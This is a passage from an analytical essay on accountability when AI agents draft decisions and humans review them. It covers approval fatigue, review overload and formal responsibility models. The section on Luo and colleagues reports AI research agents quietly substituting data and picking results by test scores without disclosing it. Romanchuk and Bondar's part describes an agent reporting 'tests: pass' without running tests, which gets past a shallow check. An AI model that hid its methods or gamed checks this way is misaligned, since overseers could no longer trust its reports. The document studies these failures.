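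Participants also had to explain each decision, and they were able to do so. One wrote that the camera had broken, so the drone couldn't continue on its path. Many of their choices were wrong, but the reasons were their own, as a ban on unaccountable designs would require. They had ten seconds of video after the alarm and up to seven more to choose, which is about as much time as the insurer's doctor has for each file. That was enough to form a reason based on a few sensor readings, but a medical record contains far more information. The participants were also not drone experts, and they lost nothing if the drone crashed.

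### Approving by habit

The insurer's doctor has a real choice, but she has to make it 1,200 times a day. Programmers who use coding agents are in a similar position. Claude Code, a coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that follows, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

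That number is weak evidence by itself. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic concedes, and a careful user should approve nearly all of those. A 97% approval rate would be alarming only if more than 3% of the commands should have been refused.

According to Anthropic figures reported by the software blog Hyrax, human testers caught a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 test cases (13.6%). A classifier, a program that judges each command automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

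The drop from 17% to 5% suggests that volume reduces attention. But the testers missed about five dangerous commands in six even when they had just started, so fatigue can't fully explain the misses. They may have trusted the agent, lacked the knowledge to recognise the danger, or seen too little on the screen to judge. This is a problem for supporters of a ban because it fits Green's doubt that people can do what oversight policies ask of them, even when they aren't rushed. How far the result applies to other work depends on how well the danger was hidden. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, which it used to justify letting the agent run with fewer interruptions. It says business customers who adopted the automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes.

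The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to the Hyrax blog, which infers that they read plans carefully but approve single requests by reflex. This is plausible, although a plan that differs from what one asked for is also easier to notice than a dangerous command. Still, users who reject this many plans are clearly using their authority. Reviewers may do better when software gives them fewer, larger decisions to make.

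The insurer could use this idea only in part. One plan can cover a hundred commands because they all serve the same purpose, but with a hundred patients, somebody still has to judge each record individually.

Researchers call excessive trust in automated advice *automation bias*. It leads people to follow bad advice (errors of commission) and to overlook problems because the system didn't flag them (errors of omission). *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a survey of existing reviews, finds warnings in the medical literature about both kinds of error and about misplaced confidence in text that is fluent but wrong.

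The survey's most direct comparison comes from a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, who pooled studies of clinicians working with large language models. Some estimates favoured the combination of human and AI, but the pooled results were too imprecise to show whether it would help in a new setting. Nobody can yet assume that adding a doctor to a medical AI system, or the system to the doctor's work, will reduce mistakes. An organisation would have to measure the effect for the task in question.

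### More work than the reviewers can read

Short tests can't show how an organisation responds when its output outgrows its reviewers over many months. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Programmers there submit their work as *pull requests*, proposed changes that a colleague traditionally reads before the company merges them into its product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

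The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Not all of the increase was due to the tools. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and estimated that AI raised output by about 46%.

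The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because it also had more developers. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The way the company checked its code changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| With any review by a human | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
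| With an automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged into the product | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment afterward. Based on the figures, there were about 310 pull requests by the end for every 100 at the start. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number without one rose from 61 to about 245.

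The median reviewer did not write more comments as the workload rose, although one would expect more if reviewers had stayed as attentive as before. Still, a reviewer who approves something without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong.

Opponents of a ban can fairly point out that code quality did not obviously fall. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same. In the two weeks after a change written by AI, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the codebase than to submit a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but caution that such measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although by their own count it fell by six percentage points. The company had also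 set a generous budget for AI tools, and developers chose when to start using them.

Even if quality did hold up, that would answer only the argument about errors. By the end, about a third of the changes had no human review, so no reviewer could have given reasons for approving them. This hardly matters for most software, because a change to a menu isn't a consequential decision about anybody. The case is more useful for showing how an organisation behaves when review becomes the bottleneck. This one could have slowed down or trained more reviewers. It had money, since its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. But it mostly let the extra work bypass human reviewers, and no law encouraged or discouraged that choice.

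In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

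The fall in both groups suggests that the amount of code matters more than who or what wrote it, though some of the second group probably used AI without leaving a trace. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before but had nearly three times as much code to read, the result would be much the same. The share of changes without signs of AI that received some human review stayed at about 80%, but reviewers had less to say about each line. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share that received some human review fell from about half to less than 30%.

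*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) seems to contradict this, because pull requests from four of the five agents it covers drew more comments on average than those from humans. He and colleagues also found about 9% more human comments on AI-written changes when they compared work of the same size by the same author in the same month. But both results measure the attention each change receives. Reviewers can look harder at each agent's change and still fall behind if there are three times as many changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) is less reassuring, since most of the open-source pull requests that people produced with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code had their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

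The programmer who asked for a change might still be able to explain it when the reviewer can't, but that is becoming less certain too. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin with developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average saved little time. If this happens widely, organisations will find it harder to recruit capable reviewers later, because fewer people will have learned the work by doing it.

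### What the finished work leaves out

More time helps a reviewer only if she can see the evidence. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) studied two AI systems that carry out machine learning research, from the first idea to the finished paper. They gave the systems an invented puzzle in which a hidden rule decides which sequences of coloured shapes are acceptable. The systems were very unlikely to have seen the puzzle in their training data, so they couldn't rely on remembering an answer.

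Both systems often used only part of the data they were given, or generated new data, and their papers did not mention this. Both also chose which results to report partly from scores on the final test, which a careful researcher would not use for that choice. To show this, Luo and colleagues gave each system five versions of a project and altered the test scores so that the weakest version looked best. One system, Agent Laboratory, then chose the strongest version only 43.5% of the time, compared with 78.5% when the scores were genuine. A reader of the paper would see one good result but not the four that the system had passed over.

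Luo and colleagues then tried to detect such flaws with a large language model. Half of the research examples they gave it had a particular flaw. The model was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the finished paper, barely better than chance, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the code and a full log of the work.

The auditor in this experiment was a program with instructions tailored to these flaws, some of which the researchers had planted. A human expert might do better or worse, but no expert can tell from a paper that the intended data were replaced if the paper doesn't mention it. The insurer's doctor would have the same problem if her screen showed only the agent's draft. If the draft mentioned only a scan that showed no injury, she could not use her six minutes or her medical training to discover that the patient's record contained a second scan.

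Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require complete logs and code for research done by AI. A reviewer could then check the evidence, but she would have much more to read. They suggest using AI to go through the records, which makes sense for finding errors. A reviewer who relies on AI for everything, though, is still trusting a machine's account of the work, just from a different machine. She would do better to use AI to find the passages that matter and then read those herself.

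### Who watches the system

The radiologist who ordered no biopsy trusted the system because it had been right more often than he had. That is a good reason only if the hospital has good records of the system's performance, and many hospitals don't keep any. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58.1% of a national sample of American hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of the hospitals that monitored it had no continuous check for drift, the change in a system's accuracy as its patients or surroundings change.

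Drift can be mild. The same review describes a system for diagnosing COVID-19 that scored about 0.70 over 19 weeks, staying between 0.66 and 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The hospital could know the drift was mild only because someone had measured the system's performance.

Often nobody clearly has the job of monitoring AI. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists, lawyers and other experts who help hospitals adopt AI for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. They describe a "responsibility vacuum" in which health systems define monitoring poorly, do it inconsistently and undervalue it. A study this small, which found some participants through others, can show how the problem arises but not how common it is.

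Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* generally thought that the hospital and the vendor should share the monitoring. Several thought the hospital should do most of it because it owes the patient a duty of care, and one objected to letting vendors "mark their own homework". Sharing is reasonable, since the vendor knows the software and the hospital knows its patients, but it can easily lead to the problem of many hands if each side assumes that the other is checking.

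Ganesh (2025), in *The 'Wild West' of Medicine*, reports that some clinicians have taken on the governance of AI themselves, often as volunteers, and struggle to get things done in hierarchical hospitals. Such a volunteer may be the first to notice that a system is failing but have no authority to switch it off. This happens because the hospital hasn't appointed a system owner with the time to watch the system and the power to stop it, not because of volume or a badly designed screen. The hospital could appoint such an owner without slowing diagnosis.

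### What an organisation can restore

Control is easiest for an organisation to restore when an interface has taken it away. The organisation can give the reviewer a button to refuse the decision, or let her change it. She may not need many options, since participants in the drone experiment felt as responsible with two as with six. But she will sometimes overrule the machine when it is right. In that experiment, the advantage in accuracy disappeared as soon as people had a second option. Where the machine is better, supporters of a ban face the same trade-off as in the triage example.

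Missing evidence is also a design fault, which an organisation can correct by showing the reviewer the patient's record as well as the draft. But she then needs more time for each case, which makes the problem of volume worse. If an insurer gave its doctor full records but still had her review 1,200 files a day, the records would not help because she would not have time to read them.

Too many decisions undermine the epistemic condition first, because reviewers stop reading before they lose the formal power to refuse. Reviewers then lose control too, since they can't use that power sensibly on files they haven't read. The remedy is more reviewers or fewer decisions, and an inspector could test for it by calculating the number of decisions per reviewer. This remedy is expensive but possible. The software company would have needed about twice the reviewers it had by the end just to return to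 its earlier workload, and still more whenever its tools got faster.

Getting reviewers to pay attention is harder. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. If that holds for today's systems, making reviewers accountable would itself help them meet the epistemic condition, but only if they have time to check.

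Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to test understanding directly through *comprehension audits*. Independent experts would pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it at short notice, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Those people would have to explain the work without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until they could. Auditors could find problems by checking a small sample. If a quarter of a company's work would fail, auditing 17 pieces chosen at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At the insurer, where the doctor can read only 60 of 1,200 files, auditing one denial chosen at random would have a 95% chance of exposing the problem.

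Nobody has yet tried such audits at a leading AI company, and the people questioned might study the work just before the meeting. The standard also requires only that at least one person understand each important part of the work, so nobody has to understand the whole. That is sensible for a large piece of software, but it would be too weak for the insurer, where one person might understand the medicine and another the policy, without either having considered both together for the patient.

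It may be easier for people to maintain their understanding of a project than to rebuild it afterwards. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, consider a project in which an AI agent does nearly all the research and no human has contributed enough to count as an author. They would prefer people to contribute more from the beginning and at important decisions, and they regard auditing the data or repeating an experiment at the end as helpful but second best. They acknowledge that researchers may not know every decision an autonomous agent made, but still want a human to take responsibility for the accuracy of the result. This is fair only if the researcher has had a chance to check the result.

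None of these studies gave qualified professionals the full record, enough time and a real power to refuse, and then tested whether they formed their own view or adopted the machine's. The testers missed most of the dangerous commands at the start of a session, which is a stronger reason for pessimism than the drone participants' ability to explain even their mistaken choices is for optimism. A law can reasonably demand records, time and the power to refuse, because an employer can provide them. Whether reviewers with all three would judge independently is still unknown, and the answer may differ between an insurance claim and a line of code.

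## Tests for whether anyone in a workflow can be accountable

An official inspecting the insurer can count its doctor's files, time her reviews and find out what happens when she tries to refuse a draft, though he can't know what she is thinking. A prohibition would need a test for judging from such facts whether anyone can be accountable. Researchers have proposed several tests, and the insurer's design does not fail all of them.

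### More decisions than anyone can check

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) starts with companies where AI agents write software and a person must approve each change. Owens and colleagues had used the term "responsibility vacuum" for hospitals in which nobody clearly had the job of monitoring AI. Romanchuk and Bondar define it more exactly, as a case where a decision took effect and no entity had both authority over it and capacity for it.

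Capacity means much the same as before, but Romanchuk and Bondar add that the person must be able to work out how the result might be wrong.

Two rates determine when a vacuum appears. *G* is the number of decisions that need approval in a given period, and *H* is the number that reviewers can properly verify in that time. For the insurer, *G* is 1,200 a day and *H* is 60, so *G*/*H* is 20. As long as *G* is no greater than *H*, a reviewer can understand every decision she approves. When *G* rises above *H*, she has less time for each one. Once *G* exceeds *H* multiplied by some threshold, τ, Romanchuk and Bondar think she stops verifying and relies on surface signals, such as a green tick from an automated check. They call this "ritual review" and believe the change is abrupt.

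They do not say how large τ is, and nobody has measured it. It depends on the reviewers, their tools and how difficult the decisions are, and the argument requires only that some threshold exists. The exact value hardly matters when G/H is 20, but it does matter if the insurer responds to a ban by giving ten doctors 120 files each a day. Together they would receive 1,200 files a day and could properly review 600, so G/H would be 2. The design would then leave a vacuum if τ is 1.5 but not if it is 3.

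An official could avoid the problem by ignoring τ and requiring that G never exceed H. He would then need to estimate only how long an informed review takes. The insurer would argue for three minutes instead of six, which would halve its ratio, but the official could check that figure by timing doctors who have to write out their reasons.

Review may not collapse as suddenly as Romanchuk and Bondar suppose. A doctor with 66 files and time for 60 might read 60 properly and sign six unread. By their definition, there would then be a vacuum for six decisions, although the ratio for the day is only 1.1. There can also be a vacuum when the average load is manageable. If all denials must go out on the day they arrive, a doctor who receives 20 files on each of four days and 220 on the fifth averages 60 a day, but she can't read most of the fifth day's files.

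Organisations often respond to mistakes by adding automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this makes matters worse if reviewers get no extra time, because looking at a row of ticks is quicker than reading the original. They describe a check that only searches an agent's report for the words "tests: pass", which the agent could have written without running any tests. When something goes wrong, the reviewer points to the checks, which rest on the agent's own report. The insurer could do the same by adding a program that marks each draft "policy terms matched", a label the doctor could easily read in 18 seconds.

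This argument is plausible but doesn't apply to every check. If a program could reliably identify lapsed policies, the insurer could stop asking the doctor to sign those refusals, and G would fall. Checks make things worse when the organisation adds them and still demands a signature on everything.

Romanchuk and Bondar claim that individual responsibility becomes impossible beyond the threshold only when four conditions hold: output can outgrow any fixed capacity for review, a person formally approves each decision, the organisation values speed over careful checking, and authority attaches to individual decisions, with nobody responsible for them as a batch. An organisation can change most of these conditions. The insurer's capacity is 60 files a day only because it employs one doctor. With 20 doctors its ratio would be 1, but it would have to stop the agent's output from growing faster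 than its staff.

They offer organisations three remedies:

- **Slow down.** The organisation limits its output to what people can verify and gives up much of the speed it gained from automation.
- **Appoint an owner for a batch or a whole system.** This person answers for overall results and accepts that some individual decisions will be wrong.
- **Let the system decide.** The organisation gives the software formal authority and accepts liability for what it does. Romanchuk and Bondar concede that this only makes the vacuum official.

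Supporters of a ban would welcome slower output but reject handing over the decision. A system owner may remove the accountability vacuum for some decisions and not others. The insurer's medical director might understand a decision to release a day's 1,200 denials, because she has seen the agent's error rate and a tested sample. She would then have both the authority and the capacity for that decision. But she could not reconstruct why the agent refused one patient's operation, so the vacuum would remain for that refusal.

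The word "entity" in the definition is also a problem. A second AI agent with formal power to approve denials, and enough computing time to examine every file, would seem to meet the definition even though no human understood anything. Romanchuk and Bondar deny that giving software authority would solve the problem for individual decisions, but nothing in their definition explains why. Anyone borrowing the definition for a rule would have to replace "entity" with "human." Their paper is also a preprint that was posted without peer review, and it contains no data. Its main contribution is a ratio that anyone can calculate from a staff list and a day's log.

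### What a reviewer needs

A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the reviewer can do anything with her time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed conference paper by computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, names four conditions a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system. She needs *causal power*, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it, and *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation and of what she can do. She also needs *self-control*, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, and *fitting intentions*, which means that she wants to do the job properly.

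The insurer's doctor has causal power because she can refuse any draft. She would lack it if her screen let her only approve a denial or send it back to herself. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" and compare them to a stop button that doesn't work. Their test is better here than that of Romanchuk and Bondar, who define authority as the formal right to trigger a decision. The doctor who can't refuse still has that right and has time to understand each file, so by their definition there is no vacuum. A rule should therefore require the power to refuse as well as the power to approve.

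She lacks epistemic access to the 1,140 files she can't read. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the task, so they would accept a reviewer who was unsure about some details.

Self-control is harder to judge. It includes the ability to keep one's attention on the work, so a job fails this condition if it is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A factory worker who hits a stop button by reflex to save a colleague meets the condition, even though he had only a split second. The workload ratio doesn't account for lapses in attention. A doctor who reads 60 files in six hours without a break has a ratio of 1, but by the fiftieth she may no longer be taking in what she reads.

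Fitting intentions in an overseer matter more for safety than for accountability. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He is unfit for the job, but he knows what he is doing and could do otherwise, so a forum can demand his reasons, condemn them and punish him. Sterz and colleagues say that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, and they add intentions only to make oversight effective. A ban on unaccountable designs can therefore leave intentions out, which helps because inspectors can't easily observe them.

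Whether someone can be accountable also depends on what the oversight is for. Suppose the insurer gives the doctor a chart of refusal rates and a switch that stops the agent. When refusals involving one kind of scan suddenly double, she stops the agent and prevents a great deal of harm. She oversees that risk effectively, but she still can't say why the agent refused a particular patient last week. An official would have to ask about causal power, epistemic access and self-control for the individual refusal, because meeting those conditions for the system as a whole doesn't settle whether she met them in that case.

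Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each condition is enough. They regard the vagueness as useful because a factory robot and a hiring tool call for different kinds of oversight. To make the conditions more concrete, they list 16 factors that usually make them easier or harder to meet, such as training, expertise, exhaustion, time pressure and ways to intervene that work. An inspector could use the list as a prompt to check working hours and training records and to try the override himself. The list doesn't show how much each factor matters, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the links between factors and conditions still need empirical research.

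Sterz and colleagues point out that making reviewers accountable can encourage them to pay attention, but can also discourage them from disagreeing with the machine if they must file a report every time they do. If the insurer's doctor had to justify each rejected draft but could approve one with a click, approval would be the safer choice for her. The insurer could remove this imbalance by requiring her to give reasons for both. Sterz and colleagues also suggest showing her the agent's conclusion only after she has reached her own.

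### Whose reasons the system follows

People debating autonomous weapons introduced the term *meaningful human control* for the idea that humans should stay in control of these weapons and morally responsible for the weapons' actions. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions, tracking and tracing. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) explain these conditions in their preprint *Meaningful human control* and try to turn them into something engineers can use.

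*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. In the same sense, the mercury in a thermometer tracks temperature, because it moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or interacts with the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of it and its possible effects.

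An official could test tracking at the insurer without inspecting the agent's internal workings. He could take a claim that the agent refused, add a scan showing that the patient needs the operation, and see whether the new draft approves it. Then he could change only the patient's postcode and see whether the draft stays the same. But somebody must first decide which reasons the agent should track. An agent that refused the most expensive claims would closely track the managers' interest in saving money, and patients would object that this was the wrong reason. An agent could also respond perfectly to every medical fact without any human reading the files, so tracking is a good test of whether the decisions are sound but doesn't show whether anyone can answer for them.

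Tracing does not guarantee accountability, because one informed person is enough to satisfy it, and that person may be a designer. If the insurer's chief engineer understood how the agent works and what a wrongful refusal does to a patient, the system might pass, even though she has no authority over claims and has never seen the patient's record.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derive four specific properties from the two conditions. Two of them concern how people define the system's proper uses and how well people and software understand each other's limits. Another, based on work by Flemisch and others, is more useful for a ban because it says that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability. The insurer gives its doctor responsibility for 1,200 files and authority over all of them, but she can judge only 60. Her authority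 exceeds her ability, so she needs more time or fewer files. The doctor with two useless buttons can judge every file but cannot stop anything. She needs a way to refuse, because her responsibility exceeds her authority.

A reviewer may lack information rather than time. In one of their examples, a program scores recorded job interviews by the candidates' facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice, and the employer gets no explanation of the scores. They warn that a manager with the final say may just approve the program's recommendations. An extra hour with the scores would not help him much, though he could use it to watch the interviews.

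The remaining property that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose is that people should be able to follow links between human decisions and what the system does. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about a system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. It should also be easy to find the human decisions that led to any outcome. They admit that this may demand more than the original tracing condition.

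An official could test whether anyone is accountable by picking one refusal and asking the insurer who signed it, who set the daily number, who approved the agent for use and who decided that one doctor was enough. A record of such answers, if officials had kept it honestly, might have shortened the inquiries into Robodebt. Even with a complete record, someone would still need to check whether the signer was able to review the case, because the record may name a person who never read the file.

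### Dividing responsibility into shares

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint from April, make a much bolder claim. They say they can prove that once AI agents in certain systems become autonomous enough, nobody can allocate responsibility for the results in a legitimate way, and that audits and oversight boards cannot change this. If they were right, a law could set a numerical limit on autonomy. Their proof rests on four axioms:

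1. *Attributability.* Only someone whose actions affected an outcome can bear responsibility for it.
2. *Foreseeability.* Nobody's share of responsibility can exceed the probability they could have given to that type of outcome when they acted.
3. *Non-vacuity.* At least one participant has a share above some minimum.
4. *Completeness.* The shares add up to exactly 1.

The theorem applies only to loops in which people and AI agents influence one another. In one of the paper's examples, a diagnostic program passes its findings to a program that recommends treatment, a physician reviews the recommendation, and her response goes back to the diagnostic program. Some outcomes arise only from interaction within such a loop, so by the first axiom only the participants can be responsible for them.

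Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of hers. Let *a* be the lowest product among the agents in the loop. They argue that no participant can predict the outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*, so by the foreseeability axiom no share can be larger than that. With *n* participants, the shares can add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). They must add up to 1, which is possible only if

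*a* ≤ 1 − 1/*n*.

For a loop of three participants, the autonomy threshold is two thirds. If autonomy is 0.8, each participant can bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility, so together they can bear at most 0.6 and the remaining 0.4 belongs to nobody. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example, the illustrative figures give an autonomy of only 0.175, so the shares could add up to as much as 2.475, which is more than the 1 needed.

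The arithmetic is correct, so the conclusion depends on the assumptions. Foreseeability is the least convincing axiom. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a stranger and pulls the trigger. He could put the chance of the stranger's death at one in six, so the axiom would assign him at most a sixth of the responsibility if the stranger died. But nearly everyone would hold him fully responsible, because he knowingly took the risk.

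The limit also depends on how someone describes the outcome. If one in a hundred of the insurer's denials is wrong, its managers could think there was only a 1% chance of wrongly refusing a particular patient, but be almost certain that some patient would be wrongly refused that day. Tibebu and Shemtaga sort outcomes into types, so the managers' maximum share could be tiny or nearly complete depending on who defines the types.

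Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed amount that people must divide. Kiener's two assassins, who each fire a fatal bullet, are both fully responsible, so their shares would add up to 2. Sterz and colleagues also allow several people to be responsible for the same risk. Under the legal doctrine of joint and several liability, courts can hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole of a harm that can't be divided. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this doctrine to support allocating responsibility completely, but it is better evidence that shares can overlap.

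They consider accepting a total below 1 and find that this only raises the threshold. That does not answer the objection that nobody has to add up the shares at all. They accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

Oddly, adding participants can also stop the theorem from ruling out an allocation, even if nobody understands the outcome any better. If seven more join the loop of three and autonomy stays at 0.8, each can still bear at most 0.2, but the maximum total rises to 2, which is enough for an allocation. In practice, adding people usually makes it harder to find someone who can answer for the outcome, as in the problem of many hands.

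In this model, AI agents can also hold shares of responsibility. If the physician and the two programs in the hospital could all foresee an outcome equally well, an allocation in proportion to foresight would give each of them a third, so software would bear two thirds. That doesn't help a patient who wants a person to explain the decision. Yet if only humans could hold shares, the physician would have to bear all of the responsibility, which would violate the foreseeability axiom whenever autonomy was above zero. Every such loop with one human in it would then fail the axioms, however careful she was, which suggests that they are too strict.

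Staying below the threshold does not by itself show that the shares reach 1, because 1 − *a* is only an upper limit on what people can foresee, and their actual foresight might be much lower. To rule this out, Tibebu and Shemtaga appeal to a principle about legal causation instead of deriving the result from their model. They also report that 3,000 randomly generated systems matched the theorem exactly. But they calculated the unassigned share with the theorem's own formula, so the simulations could hardly have contradicted it. They acknowledge that these tests show only that the model is consistent.

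The theorem gives the wrong answer for the insurer. The agent drafts, the doctor signs, and nothing goes back to the agent, so there is no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that accountability is always achievable in one-way arrangements, however autonomous the software is. If the agent learned from the doctor's signatures, the two would form a loop with a threshold of 0.5. But one method Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest for estimating how often an agent acts outside human approval uses records of what people approved and rejected. If the doctor signed every draft without reading it, the agent's autonomy measured by that method would be close to zero.

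These objections do not undermine one of their suggestions, that AI agents should not observe and adapt to a reviewer's responses while the same decision is under way. Following this suggestion would make it easier to tell what the reviewer contributed, and an organisation could do so without accepting the axioms.

### Responsibility for the gap itself

Even if no one is responsible for an outcome, someone may be responsible for the fact that no one is. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) work out when this is so. They call a person responsible for a bad outcome if she could have taken an action that would have prevented it, whatever others did afterwards.

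In Jiang and Naumov's main example, two factories stand by a river, each with 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms will kill the fish. Factory A decides first whether to dump its pollutant, and factory B decides once it knows what A has done. If A dumps, B can no longer save the fish, so B isn't responsible. But A couldn't have guaranteed their survival either, because B might have dumped its own pollutant. By this definition, neither factory is responsible for the dead fish. If A had held back, though, B could have saved the fish and would have been responsible if they died. A could therefore have made sure that someone would be responsible for any deaths, so Jiang and Naumov say that A has *second-order responsibility*.

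They also give an example from their own profession. If a reviewer doesn't review a conference paper assigned to him, he is responsible. If nobody was assigned the paper, the conference chair is responsible. If the chair is ill and has no replacement, there is a gap at the chair's level too, and one must look further up. Jiang and Naumov prove that this search always ends if *n* people each act once, in order, knowing what the earlier ones did, and some combination of their actions would have been acceptable. If the outcome is bad, someone is responsible for it at level *n* or lower.

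This result is more useful to supporters of a ban than to opponents. Supporters have to decide whom the law should penalise, and the result points to whoever could have ensured that someone was accountable. Opponents could use it to argue that someone is always accountable in the end, but the conference chair, like the managers who chose the insurer's design, can answer only for the arrangement and not for the decision.

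Under the model as it stands, however, the doctor at the insurer would be responsible for a wrongful denial that the agent drafted, because she could have prevented it with certainty by refusing to sign. That leaves no gap for the managers to answer for. The model doesn't account for whether she had time to discover that the draft was wrong. If she had only the two useless buttons, she could not have stopped the denial. A gap would then appear, and the managers would have second-order responsibility because they could have given her a working way to refuse.

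Counting only the actions that the overloaded doctor could have known to take would give the same result in her case. That is a sensible fix, but Jiang and Naumov's proof doesn't cover it. The proof also assumes that each person acts only once, which is a poor fit for a company where successive managers keep raising the workload.

Jiang and Naumov also show that checking whether responsibility up to a given level always closes the gap is computationally hard, and gets harder with each level. An official could go through the possibilities by hand for the insurer, which has only a few human roles, but that might be impossible for a network of hundreds of interacting agents.

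### What an official could check

Applying the tests to several versions of the insurer's design shows most clearly how they differ. The table leaves out Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem, which does not apply to these versions because none contains a loop.

| Design | Workload ratio | Conditions for oversight | Responsibility, authority and ability | Who is responsible for a wrongful denial, on the higher-order model |
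|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor, 1,200 files | 20, a vacuum | No epistemic access to most files | Authority exceeds ability | The doctor |
| Ten doctors, 120 files each | 2, depends on τ | Epistemic access doubtful | Authority exceeds ability | The doctor who signed |
| Twenty doctors, 60 files each, no way to refuse | 1, no vacuum | No causal power | Responsibility exceeds authority | The managers, at the second level |
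| Twenty doctors, 60 files each, free to refuse | 1, no vacuum | Met, if they see the full record and stay alert | In order | The doctor who signed |

No column is sufficient by itself. An official can't tell from the workload ratio whether someone has the power to refuse, or from the higher-order model whether they have the six minutes they need. Comparing responsibility, authority and ability gives a sensible verdict on all four designs, but the official still needs the workload ratio to measure ability. Sterz and colleagues' conditions are also needed, because ability includes access to the record and the energy to read it.

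He could apply this combination with ordinary inspection methods. He could work out how long the doctors had for each file from a day's log and the staff rota. He could sit at a doctor's desk to see what the screen shows her, reject a draft to check whether the denial still goes out, and trace one refusal back to the people who set the workload. To use Tibebu and Shemtaga's limit, however, he would need to know how far an agent's beliefs depend on its supervisor's, and they concede that estimating autonomy in real systems is still a task for future research.

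The insurer would soon learn what the official counts and could then have the doctor sign once for every 20 denials. That would turn 1,200 denials into 60 decisions and reduce the ratio from 20 to 1, so the official should count the people affected rather than the signatures. The insurer could also employ 20 doctors who appeared to have enough time but spent most of it on other work. The official might notice this only by comparing the rota with the doctors' appointments.

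A doctor might have six minutes, the full record and a working way to refuse, and still approve whatever the agent drafted. Her log would look the same as a careful colleague's. To tell the two doctors apart, the official would have to question her about a file she had signed, as in a comprehension audit.

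## How the prohibited design could be defined in a rule

Before an official questions the insurer's doctor about a file, he needs to know which answers would put the insurer in breach of the law. A ban that referred only to "designs that foreseeably leave no one accountable" would not make this clear. Lawmakers would have to state in the definition itself who must answer and for what. They would also have to decide what conduct to forbid, what to compare a design with, and how much the organisation must have foreseen.

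### The conduct and the decisions

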